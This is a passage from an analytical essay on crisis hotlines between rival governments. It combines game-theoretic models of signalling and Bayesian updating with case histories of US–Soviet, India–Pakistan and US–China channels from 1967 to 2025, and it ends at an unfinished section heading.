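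A few governments that would always build a weapon can lead all the others to build one too. Suppose a government loses 100 if only its rival has the weapon and gains 1 if only it does, and its cost of building is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 80. The one in 80 governments with a cost below 1 always build. A government with a cost of 2 would rather not, but it builds because it faces a one-in-80 chance of losing 100. That makes building more likely overall, so a government with a cost of 3 builds as well. After fourteen rounds of this reasoning, every possible government builds.

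Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain, however rare aggressive governments are, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is c or less, and d is the loss from being caught without the weapon. The numbers above meet this condition.

Now let each government first announce that it is a "Dove" or a "Hawk". The announcement is free and binds nobody. All governments want the rival to stay unarmed, so one would expect them all to say whatever best achieves that, and the words to mean nothing. Baliga and Sjöström found a way for the words to carry information, in which governments sort themselves by how willing they are to arm:

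| Type of government | Cost of building | What it announces | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Builds, whatever it hears |
| Fairly tough | Middling | Hawk | Builds if the rival said Dove, refrains if the rival said Hawk |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Refrains if the rival said Dove, builds if the rival said Hawk |

The very tough say Dove because that is the best way to keep a rival unarmed. The fairly tough care most about matching their rival's choice, so they say Hawk. This provokes more rivals into building, but the fairly tough always know what their rival will do. Normal governments say Dove and mean it. Fear of the very tough had spread to everyone else through the fairly tough, who are no longer among those saying Dove. A normal government that hears "Dove" knows its rival is either normal or very tough, and if the very tough are rare enough, it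 can risk staying unarmed.

With the invented numbers above, about 78% of governments are normal under the model's equations. Neither side arms in about 62% of pairings, whereas without talk both sides always arm. In another 23%, a very tough government arms alone against a normal one that trusted it. If having the weapon alone is worth only 0.01, just one government in 8,000 would always build, and neither side arms in about 95% of pairings. Talk therefore helps a great deal, but it prevents nearly all arms races only if truly aggressive governments are extremely rare.

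Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of talk in history. Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913, and the Germans took a hawkish line. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. The cases illustrate the types but hardly test the model, since almost any negotiation would fit one of the three.

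The model also has an outcome in which both sides ignore the announcements and arm. It doesn't explain how governments come to expect one outcome rather than the other, which is arguably a reason to agree on the meaning of messages beforehand. Baliga and Sjöström set two further limits on their result. Talk won't help if striking first brings a large advantage, because then even a government that expects its rival to wait will want to attack. Talk also can't solve the problem in Schelling's warning model, where the danger comes from faulty alarms rather than doubts about what the rival wants.

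### Private words and public ones

The usual theory of crisis signals favours public statements. A leader who makes a threat in public and then backs down will suffer for it at home, so the rival has some reason to believe the threat. But the rival may also suffer at home for giving in. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, built a model in which both leaders face a domestic audience. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but it can be just as effective because the leader who receives it can concede without being punished. Kurizaki's example is the Alaska boundary dispute.

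Public commitments can raise the risk of war even when each side already knows how determined the other is. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoğlu model leaders who have this knowledge and commit themselves publicly only to gain leverage. If both do so, there may be no settlement that both can accept, which makes war possible.

Kennedy's private concession over the missiles in Turkey in 1962 fits this work well. Kurizaki's argument concerns threats, but it plausibly extends to accidents. A government could admit privately that its crew made a stupid mistake, and its rival could accept the explanation without having to defend its restraint to an angry parliament. Privacy doesn't make the explanation more believable, though. Katagiri and Min, who have tested theories of private and public signals on archival records, also warn that talks are less likely to stay private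 the higher the level at which they begin.

### What one message does to an estimate

In the earlier example of two invented rivals, Suria and Norland, suppose a blast destroys a Surian radar station near the border. Suria's leaders think there is a 30% chance that Norland attacked it and a 70% chance that a Norland missile went astray. They can revise that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They multiply the odds of an attack, 3 to 7, by the probability that an attacker would produce the evidence divided by the probability that an honest party would.

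If Norland simply denies attacking, the estimate stays at 30%. An attacker would deny it as readily as an honest government would, so the ratio is 1.

Suppose the two countries had agreed on what Norland would supply after an accident: the missile's serial number, a live view of the neighbouring launchers with their doors locked, and a visit by Surian inspectors. Norland supplies all of this after 90% of accidents and otherwise fails, perhaps because a line is down or an officer panics. It does so after only 10% of attacks, because an attacker usually needs those launchers. If the evidence arrives, the odds of an attack are 3 to 7 multiplied by 10/90, or 1 to 21, and the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 4.5%. If it does not arrive, the multiplier is 90/10, the odds are 27 to 7, and the estimate rises to about 79%.

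The result changes if Norland rarely uses the channel, supplying the evidence after only 10% of accidents and 1% of attacks. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such blasts, 700 of them accidents and 300 attacks.

| What Suria receives | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain denial, which Norland always sends | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Agreed evidence, channel in regular use | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
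| No evidence, channel in regular use | 70 | 270 | 79% |
| Agreed evidence, channel rarely used | 70 | 3 | 4% |
| No evidence, channel rarely used | 630 | 297 | 32% |

Evidence sent over a rarely used channel is as convincing as evidence sent over a busy one. But it seldom arrives on the rarely used channel, so Suria's beliefs barely change when none comes. Agreeing on content in advance makes a message informative, because both sides know what an honest government would be able to show, and using the channel habitually makes silence informative too.

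Habit also has a drawback. If a storm cuts the line just after the blast, Suria will hear nothing and may conclude that an attack is under way. The risk centres' routine line tests partly address this by helping officers tell a dead line from a silent rival. However, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that if a government would find it hard to hide planning for a hostile policy, the absence of any sign of planning is evidence that there is none. Suria could therefore take some comfort from seeing no preparations in Norland, provided it would expect to see any that were under way.

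The 10% is the most worrying figure, because an attacker who knows that the agreed evidence will calm Suria has a strong reason to fake it. If attackers learned to supply it 60% of the time, the evidence would lower the estimate only to about 22%. Schelling recognized this problem in 1960. He thought that in most cases telling the truth would not be enough, and that a government would have to authenticate facts about where its forces were. It would have to show both that it did not mean to attack and that it could not exploit the rival's restraint.

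Schelling also distinguished between using an inspection system to catch a government that is hiding something and using it to help an innocent government prove its innocence. Radar that bombers could evade might still be good enough for the second purpose if the bombers deliberately "parade" in front of it. An ordinary inspector looks for signs of cheating over months and takes comfort from finding none. A crisis leaves no time for that, so each side needs positive evidence of what the other is doing.

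Schelling took one case from the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, who had imagined Soviet bombers taking off because of meteors on a radar screen and meeting American bombers over the Arctic. The two governments would have hours at best to find a way to turn both fleets round in a sequence that left neither side exposed, and each would have to see the other comply. Schelling concluded that the governments should work out such proposals beforehand and build more inspection capacity than they needed from day to day. Inspectors monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, for instance, might have the radios and training to verify a standdown in an emergency.

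### When a safeguard invites the risk it covers

An opponent of such arrangements can accept all this and still object that they encourage recklessness. This is moral hazard, or taking more risk because a safeguard has reduced the expected harm. Chinese officials have made a version of this objection to American proposals for "guardrails".

Suppose Norland is considering a naval patrol close to Suria's coast. The patrol is worth 10 to Norland, and a crisis would mean a loss of 100. Without a hotline, there is a 15% chance that the patrol will lead to a crisis, so the expected loss is 15 and Norland keeps its ships at home. A hotline lowers the chance to 5% and the expected loss to 5, so Norland sends the ships. The hotline has therefore raised the risk of a crisis from zero to 5%.

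If the patrol is worth 20, Norland sends it with or without the hotline, and the safeguard cuts the risk from 15% to 5%.

Which of the two cases applies depends on whether the patrol would have sailed without the safeguard. In this example, the objection holds only for patrols worth between 5 and 15 to Norland, because the hotline doesn't change whether Norland sends patrols worth less (which stay home) or more (which sail). Over many patrols, the hotline cuts the number of crises per patrol by two-thirds, so it increases the total only if the number of patrols more than triples. A government seldom reveals what a patrol is worth to it, but its past conduct is a fair guide. If it was already sending ships regularly before the hotline was installed, it evidently thought the patrols were worth the higher risk.

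The model also explains why the two sides may disagree about a hotline even if both are reasoning sensibly. Norland counts only its own losses. Suria gets nothing from the patrol and would suffer some of the harm from a crisis, so if the danger keeps the ships away, Suria is better off without a hotline that would reduce it. If the ships are coming anyway, refusing the hotline makes each visit more dangerous for both sides. Suria might still refuse in the hope that the danger will eventually change Norland's mind, but it would face the higher risk in the meantime.

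### The case for keeping a rival guessing

Some strategists would go further and keep the rival uncertain on purpose. Schelling himself supplied much of the argument. No government can plan for every contingency or fully control its forces on the brink of war, so a confrontation can get out of hand even when both sides are trying to contain it. That possibility is a deterrent, and a government can credibly threaten to enter a situation in which a nuclear war might start by accident, even where a threat to start one over a minor provocation may not be believable. A channel that makes accidents less dangerous weakens this kind of threat.

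Schelling also considered the worry that the Soviet Union might feel freer to attack other countries if it were sure that the United States would never strike first. He replied that losing the threat of a first strike could make the threat of a limited reprisal more believable. Once neither side could hope to win by a surprise attack, a limited reprisal would be less likely to look like the start of an all-out war. He cautioned that limited reprisals would still not be safe, and he did not claim to know whether deterrence would be stronger or weaker on balance. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) describes cooperation with an enemy against surprise attack as part of a national military policy rather than a renunciation of it.

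A rival should not know everything. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a large part of the American B-36 bomber force, and thought it better that neither side should learn of the other's moments of weakness as they happened. This is a reason to choose the contents of a message carefully, as the drafters of the launch notices did.

A better reply to the case for uncertainty is that it treats two kinds of doubt as one. Not knowing how Norland would respond to an attack may well make Suria more cautious, but if Suria suspects that Norland has already attacked, it will require less evidence before striking back, which is how Schelling's false alarms multiply. Norland can remove the second kind of doubt by proving that a blast was an accident, without revealing what it would do in a war.

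## How the United States and Russia, and India and Pakistan, have used their channels

President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, were the first leaders to use the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. They exchanged twenty messages in six days, and the American government has since released them all. No later crisis has left such a full record. In some of the messages the two men explained what their forces were doing, as the link's designers had hoped, but in one Kosygin threatened to use force.

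### Twenty messages in six days

The crisis that led to the Six-Day War began on 12 May 1967, when the Soviet government gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) found that neither superpower used the hotline in the three weeks before the war. On 28 May, President Johnson used ordinary diplomatic channels to ask Soviet Premier Kosygin to act in parallel with him, but he had received no answer when Israel attacked on 5 June.

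Kosygin opened the exchange that morning. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the American ambassador Llewellyn Thompson's recollection that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. The American operators asked the Moscow operators how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's first reply began "Comrade Kosygin", and the Russians wondered if he was making fun of them.

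Kosygin's first message called vaguely for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to put pressure on Israel. Simon and Simon think all of it could have waited a few hours. The message mentions only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours, so they suspect that Soviet officials wrote it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. They concede that the Soviet leaders may not have known that Syria and Jordan were fighting.

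On 6 June slow internal communications hurt the Soviet side. Its leaders had apparently decided overnight to demand a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, but Kosygin's message making that demand went out ten hours later, while the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, was negotiating in New York on old instructions. A deputy foreign minister finally rang New York on an open telephone line to say that new orders were coming. The new orders allowed Fedorenko to settle for a ceasefire without a withdrawal, and he did. Thompson recalled that this surprised the Americans, who would probably have accepted the withdrawal as well.

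Soviet newspapers and radio were also accusing American forces of joining the attack. Johnson complained about this on 6 June in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Simon and Simon found that Soviet officials then asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. The crews said no, and the Soviet media dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting the accusation.

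The exchange that officials praised most came on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that torpedoes had hit the ship and that American aircraft were on their way to it. Soviet crews who saw those planes heading for the war zone might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Thompson said the message made a big impression on the Russians. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the link had been invented for this purpose, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

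Two days later Israeli troops were advancing into Syria, and Kosygin warned that unless they stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take steps "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure those words were there. Time stamps in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and that Johnson had a rough translation by 9:05. Johnson sent his reply at 9:39, and Kosygin answered five minutes later. The two sides sent six messages in just over three hours. Each of Kosygin's reached Johnson in English within 21 minutes, while Khrushchev's Friday letter in 1962 had taken more than eleven hours.

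Some of Johnson's advisers worried that a polite reply would look like backing down. He sent one anyway, but he also agreed to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. The CIA director, Richard Helms, reasoned that Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would immediately report the move to Moscow, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson thus made his threat with the ships rather than in his messages. An American official had meanwhile gone to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Israel had taken the Golan Heights by the time the televised debate at the United Nations showed that it had accepted a ceasefire, and tension eased.

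Johnson told Kosygin two weeks later that their messages had helped "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon agree only in part. They call the ultimatum reckless and credit the outcome mainly to the Americans' level-headed reaction. They also worry about the speed of the exchange. A KGB officer had orders to sound out an American official about what would happen if the Soviet Union intervened, over lunch on 10 June. By the time the lunch took place, the leaders had finished threatening and reassuring each other.

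### A threat by telephone, and a nuclear alert

The two governments again backed opposite sides when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. On 22 October the UN Security Council ordered a ceasefire that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had negotiated in Moscow. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) contains the record of Kissinger's stop in Israel that day, when he told the Israelis there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if their forces moved during his flight home. Israeli forces moved that night and began to encircle Egypt's Third Army.

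The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline the next day. In his *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, which arrived at 12:36 p.m., he told Nixon that the reason for Israel's "treachery" was "more obvious to you". Nixon replied 34 minutes later, suggesting that Egypt was at fault and promising to insist that Israel observe the truce. His reply did not answer Brezhnev's suspicion, which was partly correct, that Kissinger had made a deal with the Israelis.

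The most dangerous message of the war came by telephone rather than by hotline. Just before 10 p.m. on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador called Kissinger and dictated a letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and said that if Nixon refused, he would have to consider acting "unilaterally". At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide, including units with nuclear weapons, to a higher state of alert, DEFCON III. The written reply reached the Soviet embassy six hours after that order. The ambassador called Kissinger to ask why the Americans were trying to create the impression of a dangerous crisis, and Kissinger misleadingly blamed domestic politics.

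According to the memoirs of Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official, which Burr draws on, Brezhnev himself added the sentence about acting alone, and nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, meant to send troops or expected a military response. American accounts conflict. In his memoirs, Nixon says he asked for a firm reaction, but Burr writes that he was overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal and did not see the letter until the next day. Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat the following afternoon that Brezhnev was bluffing, but said years later that he had not thought so.

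American officials believed the front was quiet, while Brezhnev believed Israel was still attacking. Burr suggests that poor communications on the Soviet side may explain the difference. The immediate crisis eased on 25 October, when the Security Council created a UN force. Kissinger then pressed Israel to let food and medicine through to the trapped army. On 27 October, Nixon finally explained the alert in his *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, which quoted Brezhnev's threat.

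Other presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. Miller cites Kissinger's memoirs, which describe a hotline message during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan as a way "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed to have used the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency. Such a message may still be informative, because a leader who learns that a rival feels threatened can reconsider. But it also makes the hotline less valuable as a sign of good will.

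### The rocket that Norway had announced

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a note about three research rockets. It gave the map coordinates of the launch site and of the areas where each stage would fall, which is more than the 1988 US-Soviet launch agreement requires. But it gave a 27-day launch window, covering any morning between 15 January and 10 February, while the agreement allows four days. The note ended by saying no reply was necessary.

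One of the three, a four-stage Black Brant XII, took off on 25 January 1995, and Russia's early-warning system classified it as a possible attack. A Russian military newspaper later explained that its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched Trident missile, which an attacker might explode high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radar before the main strike. Officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. None of the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) mentions a call to Oslo or Washington during the flight.

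The usual explanation is that the Norwegian note got lost between the Russian foreign ministry and the radar crews. It may instead have reached the crews without anyone noticing what was new in it. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from the same range, all much smaller than this one. Saying so in the first line of the note might have helped more than all the coordinates it gave.

Analysts disagree about how close the world came to disaster. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, because President Boris Yeltsin had opened the briefcase that linked him to his nuclear commanders. Yeltsin said he had used it. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also said the Russian system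 is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and rated the incident's seriousness three out of ten. The newspaper Kommersant suspected at the time that the Kremlin wanted to remind the West of its nuclear weapons while its army was struggling in Chechnya. Podvig's account seems more likely, since it fits both how quickly the alert ended and Russian officials' interest in publicising it. Even so, the internal failure was real, and it would have mattered more in a tense year.

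### Syria and Ukraine

Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria in September 2015, in airspace that an American-led coalition was already using to fight the Islamic State. Within weeks the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety and opened a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and Russia's base on the Syrian coast. Officers used the line daily, unlike the presidential hotline, which is not used regularly.

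On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, having mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. The American military's investigation found two faults in how the two sides used their line. Coalition officers had told the Russians about the strike beforehand but given the wrong location. When a Russian officer called during the attack, he chose to wait for his usual contact instead of telling whoever answered what was happening. During the 27 minutes he waited, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes.

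In April 2017 the United States used the line to warn Russian forces before it fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where some of them were stationed. The Russian government said it was suspending the memorandum, but contact continued. In February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post in eastern Syria where American troops were present. American officers were in touch with the Russian military before, during and after the fight. The Russians said the attackers were not theirs, which was at best half true, and American aircraft killed many of the attackers. The contact gave each government a way to avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

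A week after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Pentagon opened a similar line between its European headquarters and the Russian defence ministry. In November 2022, an American official told Reuters that the two sides had used it once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure. The two defence ministers also spoke by ordinary telephone in October 2022, and again in March 2023 after a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea.

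In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the American and Russian presidents was not in use. The next day Russia fired a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The spokesman said that Russia had sent Washington an automatic notice half an hour before the launch, although it was not obliged to. The Pentagon confirmed that a notice had come through the nuclear risk channels. Political contact was close to its lowest point since the Cold War, but a routine office still sent the message most likely to prevent a false alarm, early enough to alert a radar crew.

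### India's stray missile, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military put the flight at about seven minutes, so India could hardly have reached Islamabad by phone before the missile landed. India could still have called within the next hour to tell Pakistan whether to expect a second one.

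When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it reportedly did not use the hotline between the two military headquarters. A Pakistani spokesman announced the crash on 10 March and said that the missile had come from Sirsa, in northern India. Kimball (2022) writes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that India took 48 hours to confirm the launch officially. No agreement between the two countries clearly required India to report such an accident, but nothing prevented it from calling. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani institute, argues that India should have used the channels it had.

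India's first explanation was also incomplete. The defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August, an air force inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). An honest first message would therefore have had to leave out the cause and say only that the launch was an accident, the missile was unarmed and no other would follow.

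Pakistan's calm had little to do with any message from India. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* notes that Pakistan's military publicly called the missile "certainly unarmed" and declined to guess at India's intentions. The border ceasefire was holding, and Pakistan was more concerned about Afghanistan. An Indian government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But Pakistan would have found it far harder to stay calm if India had been as silent about a misfire three years later, during the fighting of May 2025.

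### The ceasefire call of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May Indian forces struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that India described as terrorist camps. Four days of air combat, drone attacks, missile strikes and shelling followed.

A hotline connects the Indian and Pakistani armies' directors general of military operations. India's, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain them, but that the Pakistanis had curtly refused and promised a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman similarly said that India had asked to talk on the first night and that Pakistan had answered that it would talk only after it had retaliated.

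Pakistan retaliated on the morning of 10 May, after Indian missiles had hit several of its air bases. India's foreign ministry says that at 12:37 p.m. Indian time the Pakistani High Commission in Delhi asked for a call between the two directors. The Pakistanis had technical trouble with the hotline, and the two men spoke at 3:35. They agreed that all firing would stop at 5 p.m. Both sides reported violations that evening, but the ceasefire held after that, and the directors spoke again on 12 May.

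President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire online before either government did and said the United States had mediated it. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent 48 hours talking to leaders on both sides. Pakistan's prime minister thanked Trump, but India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Trump in June that the two militaries had settled the matter directly, at Pakistan's request, and that India would never accept mediation. Both governments had domestic reasons for their versions. India has long insisted that its disputes with Pakistan are for the two countries alone to settle, whereas Pakistan wants outsiders involved in Kashmir. The accounts are easier to reconcile than the politicians suggest, because American pressure may have made the two sides willing to talk, while the officers on the hotline set the time of the ceasefire.

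### Which part broke

The table sorts the failures by the part of the arrangement that broke. Some cases appear twice because more than one thing went wrong.

| Part | Case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | India's missile, 2022 | No agreement clearly covered an unarmed cruise missile fired by accident |
| Channel | India–Pakistan ceasefire, 2025 | Technical trouble helped delay the call by three hours |
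| Message | Middle East war, 1973 | A quick reply avoided the question that worried Brezhnev |
| Message | Deir ez-Zor, 2016 | The advance warning gave the wrong place |
| Internal relay | Middle East war, 1967 | Instructions to New York lagged behind the leaders' exchange |
| Internal relay | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The radar crews did not know what to expect |
| Internal relay | Deir ez-Zor, 2016 | An officer held back urgent news for his usual contact |
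| Will to call | Before the 1967 war | Neither leader used the hotline for three weeks |
| Will to call | India's missile, 2022 | India let two days pass before it confirmed the launch |
| Will to call | First night of fighting, 2025 | Pakistan refused to talk until it had retaliated |

The equipment rarely failed, so a better hotline would have prevented the failure in perhaps one of the cases in this table. The relay failures look easiest to fix, because a government can do it alone by telling its duty officers who must receive a warning and practising the handover. Rivals can extend a trigger clause in a few weeks of negotiation if both want to. An agreement can do little, however, if a leader thinks silence or another round of strikes serves him better.

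### Did the calls change anything?

Supporters of these links can point first to the *Liberty*. Johnson's message took little effort, arrived while American planes could still cause alarm, and gave Kosygin something he could check and pass on. In Syria, two air forces that supported opposite sides shared a small airspace for years without fighting each other. Even the call of May 2025 was useful, because it set an hour for the fighting to stop. Without an agreed time, each army will keep shooting if it fears that the other intends one last attack, even when both want to stop.

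The view that leaders call when they already want to stop fits most of the ceasefires better than the claim that the links produced them. The Indian and Pakistani directors had the same hotline on 7 May and on 10 May. Pakistan would not talk on the first day, but its diplomats asked for the call on the fourth, after it had hit back. In 1967 the messages grew friendlier as the fighting ended, and Israel stopped after it had taken the ground it wanted. This view doesn't explain the *Liberty* message or the Oreshnik notice, because neither ended a fight. Both concerned a single event that the other side might have misread. The links have their best record with events of that kind, though nobody knows whether the misreading would have happened.

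In its review of hotlines, Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, found the theory clear but the evidence too thin to say with confidence whether hotlines make escalation less or more likely. It classed about 86% of the messages from 1967 as attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% as threats. These shares are a poor measure of danger, because the one threat on 10 June mattered more than most of the polite messages. Founders Pledge found little historical evidence for a report that the Soviet Union used the hotline in December 1984 to warn of a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and crashed in Finland. If true, this would be an almost perfect example of what a hotline is for. It found no known use of the link in 1983, when NATO's Able Archer exercise alarmed Soviet officials.

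The reviewers thought that most of a hotline's value might lie in helping to stop a nuclear war that had already begun, when other communications would be down. In their illustration, there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and a one-in-five chance that such a war grows from one that kills a million people into one that kills a billion. If a hotline built to survive the first explosions prevented one in a thousand of those escalations, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption that no crisis has tested.

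## How the United States and China have used their channels

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up a telephone link between their presidents, another between their defence ministries, a cybercrime line and several series of regular meetings. Yet American officials who tried to call Beijing in a crisis have mostly failed to reach anyone who would talk. This occasionally happened between Washington and Moscow and between the Indian and Pakistani armies too, but it has happened so often with China that some American scholars doubt Beijing wants these channels for crises at all.

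### What the two governments agreed

President Bill Clinton announced the first two arrangements in 1997, after meeting the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin. In remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, he said that a presidential hotline would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice" and that a maritime agreement would reduce the chances of miscalculation. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in Beijing on 29 April 1998. A White House (1998) fact sheet from Clinton's visit to China that June records that he and Jiang had already inaugurated the link. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998) reported that, a week after the American announcement, Russia and China opened a line between their leaders, the first that Chinese leaders had with any foreign counterpart.

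The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings rather than a hotline. The text published by FAS provides for annual meetings and for expert working groups on subjects both delegations have agreed to discuss. The suggested subjects include search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the rules of navigation.

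American defence officials proposed a military hotline in the early 2000s and got one, the defence telephone link, in February 2008. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call requires 48 hours' notice. That is slow for a crisis, since Johnson and Kosygin's whole exchange on the most dangerous day of the 1967 war lasted just over three hours.

| Arrangement | Year | Terms |
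|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link | 1998 | Secure calls between the presidents whenever the need arises |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea and in the air; both sides must agree on the topics |
| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Calls between defence leaders, with 48 hours' notice; video added in 2015 |
| Memorandum on notifying major military activities | 2014 | Not binding; notices can go over the defence telephone link |
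| Memorandum on rules of behaviour | 2014 | Not binding; covers encounters between ships and between aircraft |
| Cybercrime line | 2016 | Cybercrime and related matters |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | Meetings of defence officials on how to prevent and manage crises |

Of the five parts of a full arrangement, the two countries have plenty of channels and, in the rules of behaviour, some agreed conduct for crews. Their agreed triggers are much more limited. The 2014 memorandum on notification covers activities a military has planned, so it would not apply to a collision or a stray balloon.

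### Who answered, and when

In 1999, about a year after the direct link between the two countries' leaders was set up, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, recount that Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries.

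Jiang did use the telephone when relations were calmer. In the second quarter of 2000 he called Clinton, apparently the first time he had initiated such a call, and they talked for 40 minutes about nuclear proliferation, Korea, Taiwan and trade. Chinese think-tank analysts privately took the call as a sign that he wanted to improve relations, according to Pacific Forum (2018).

In April 2001 an American EP-3 intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, but the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer his call. Karson and Koh write that a call on the leaders' link also went unanswered.

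In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back but ignored the request. Nobody seems to have tried the defence telephone link.

When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China canceled several series of military talks in retaliation for the visit. It never formally suspended the defense telephone link, but Karson and Koh judge that the cancellations made the link unusable in practice.

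The following February an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked for a call over the defence telephone link, and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had thought the link was meant for incidents like this.

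In October 2020, rumours circulated in China that President Trump would attack Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea to help his re-election. Private experts in touch with both sides passed these fears to the Pentagon. Milley then reached his Chinese counterpart over the defence telephone link and told him that no such attack was coming. In the same week, the new Crisis Communications Working Group held its first meeting, by video. The Pentagon said both sides had agreed on the importance of timely communication during a crisis (Defense-Aerospace, 2020).

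Freeman and McFarland attribute the contrast with 2023 to what China needed to know. In 2020 Chinese commanders thought an attack might be imminent, and an American general had information about that. After the balloon came down in 2023, they already knew what had happened. The same explanation fits Belgrade and the Pelosi visit, when Beijing was aggrieved, did not need information, and could show its anger by not answering. It fits the 2001 collision less well, since both governments urgently needed to find out what had happened to their crews.

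It is hard to say how much the 2020 call achieved. Milley could have given the same assurance even if an attack had been planned, but it may have reassured the Chinese side because it answered a specific fear they had raised through people they trusted. The election also passed without an attack, which would have ended the scare even without the call.

These cases come mostly from American accounts, and failures are more likely to be reported than successes because officials complain publicly about unanswered calls, while routine calls that settle something make no news. But the refusals include the most serious incidents of the past three decades, so unreported successes would not change the overall pattern much.

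### Negotiating afterwards

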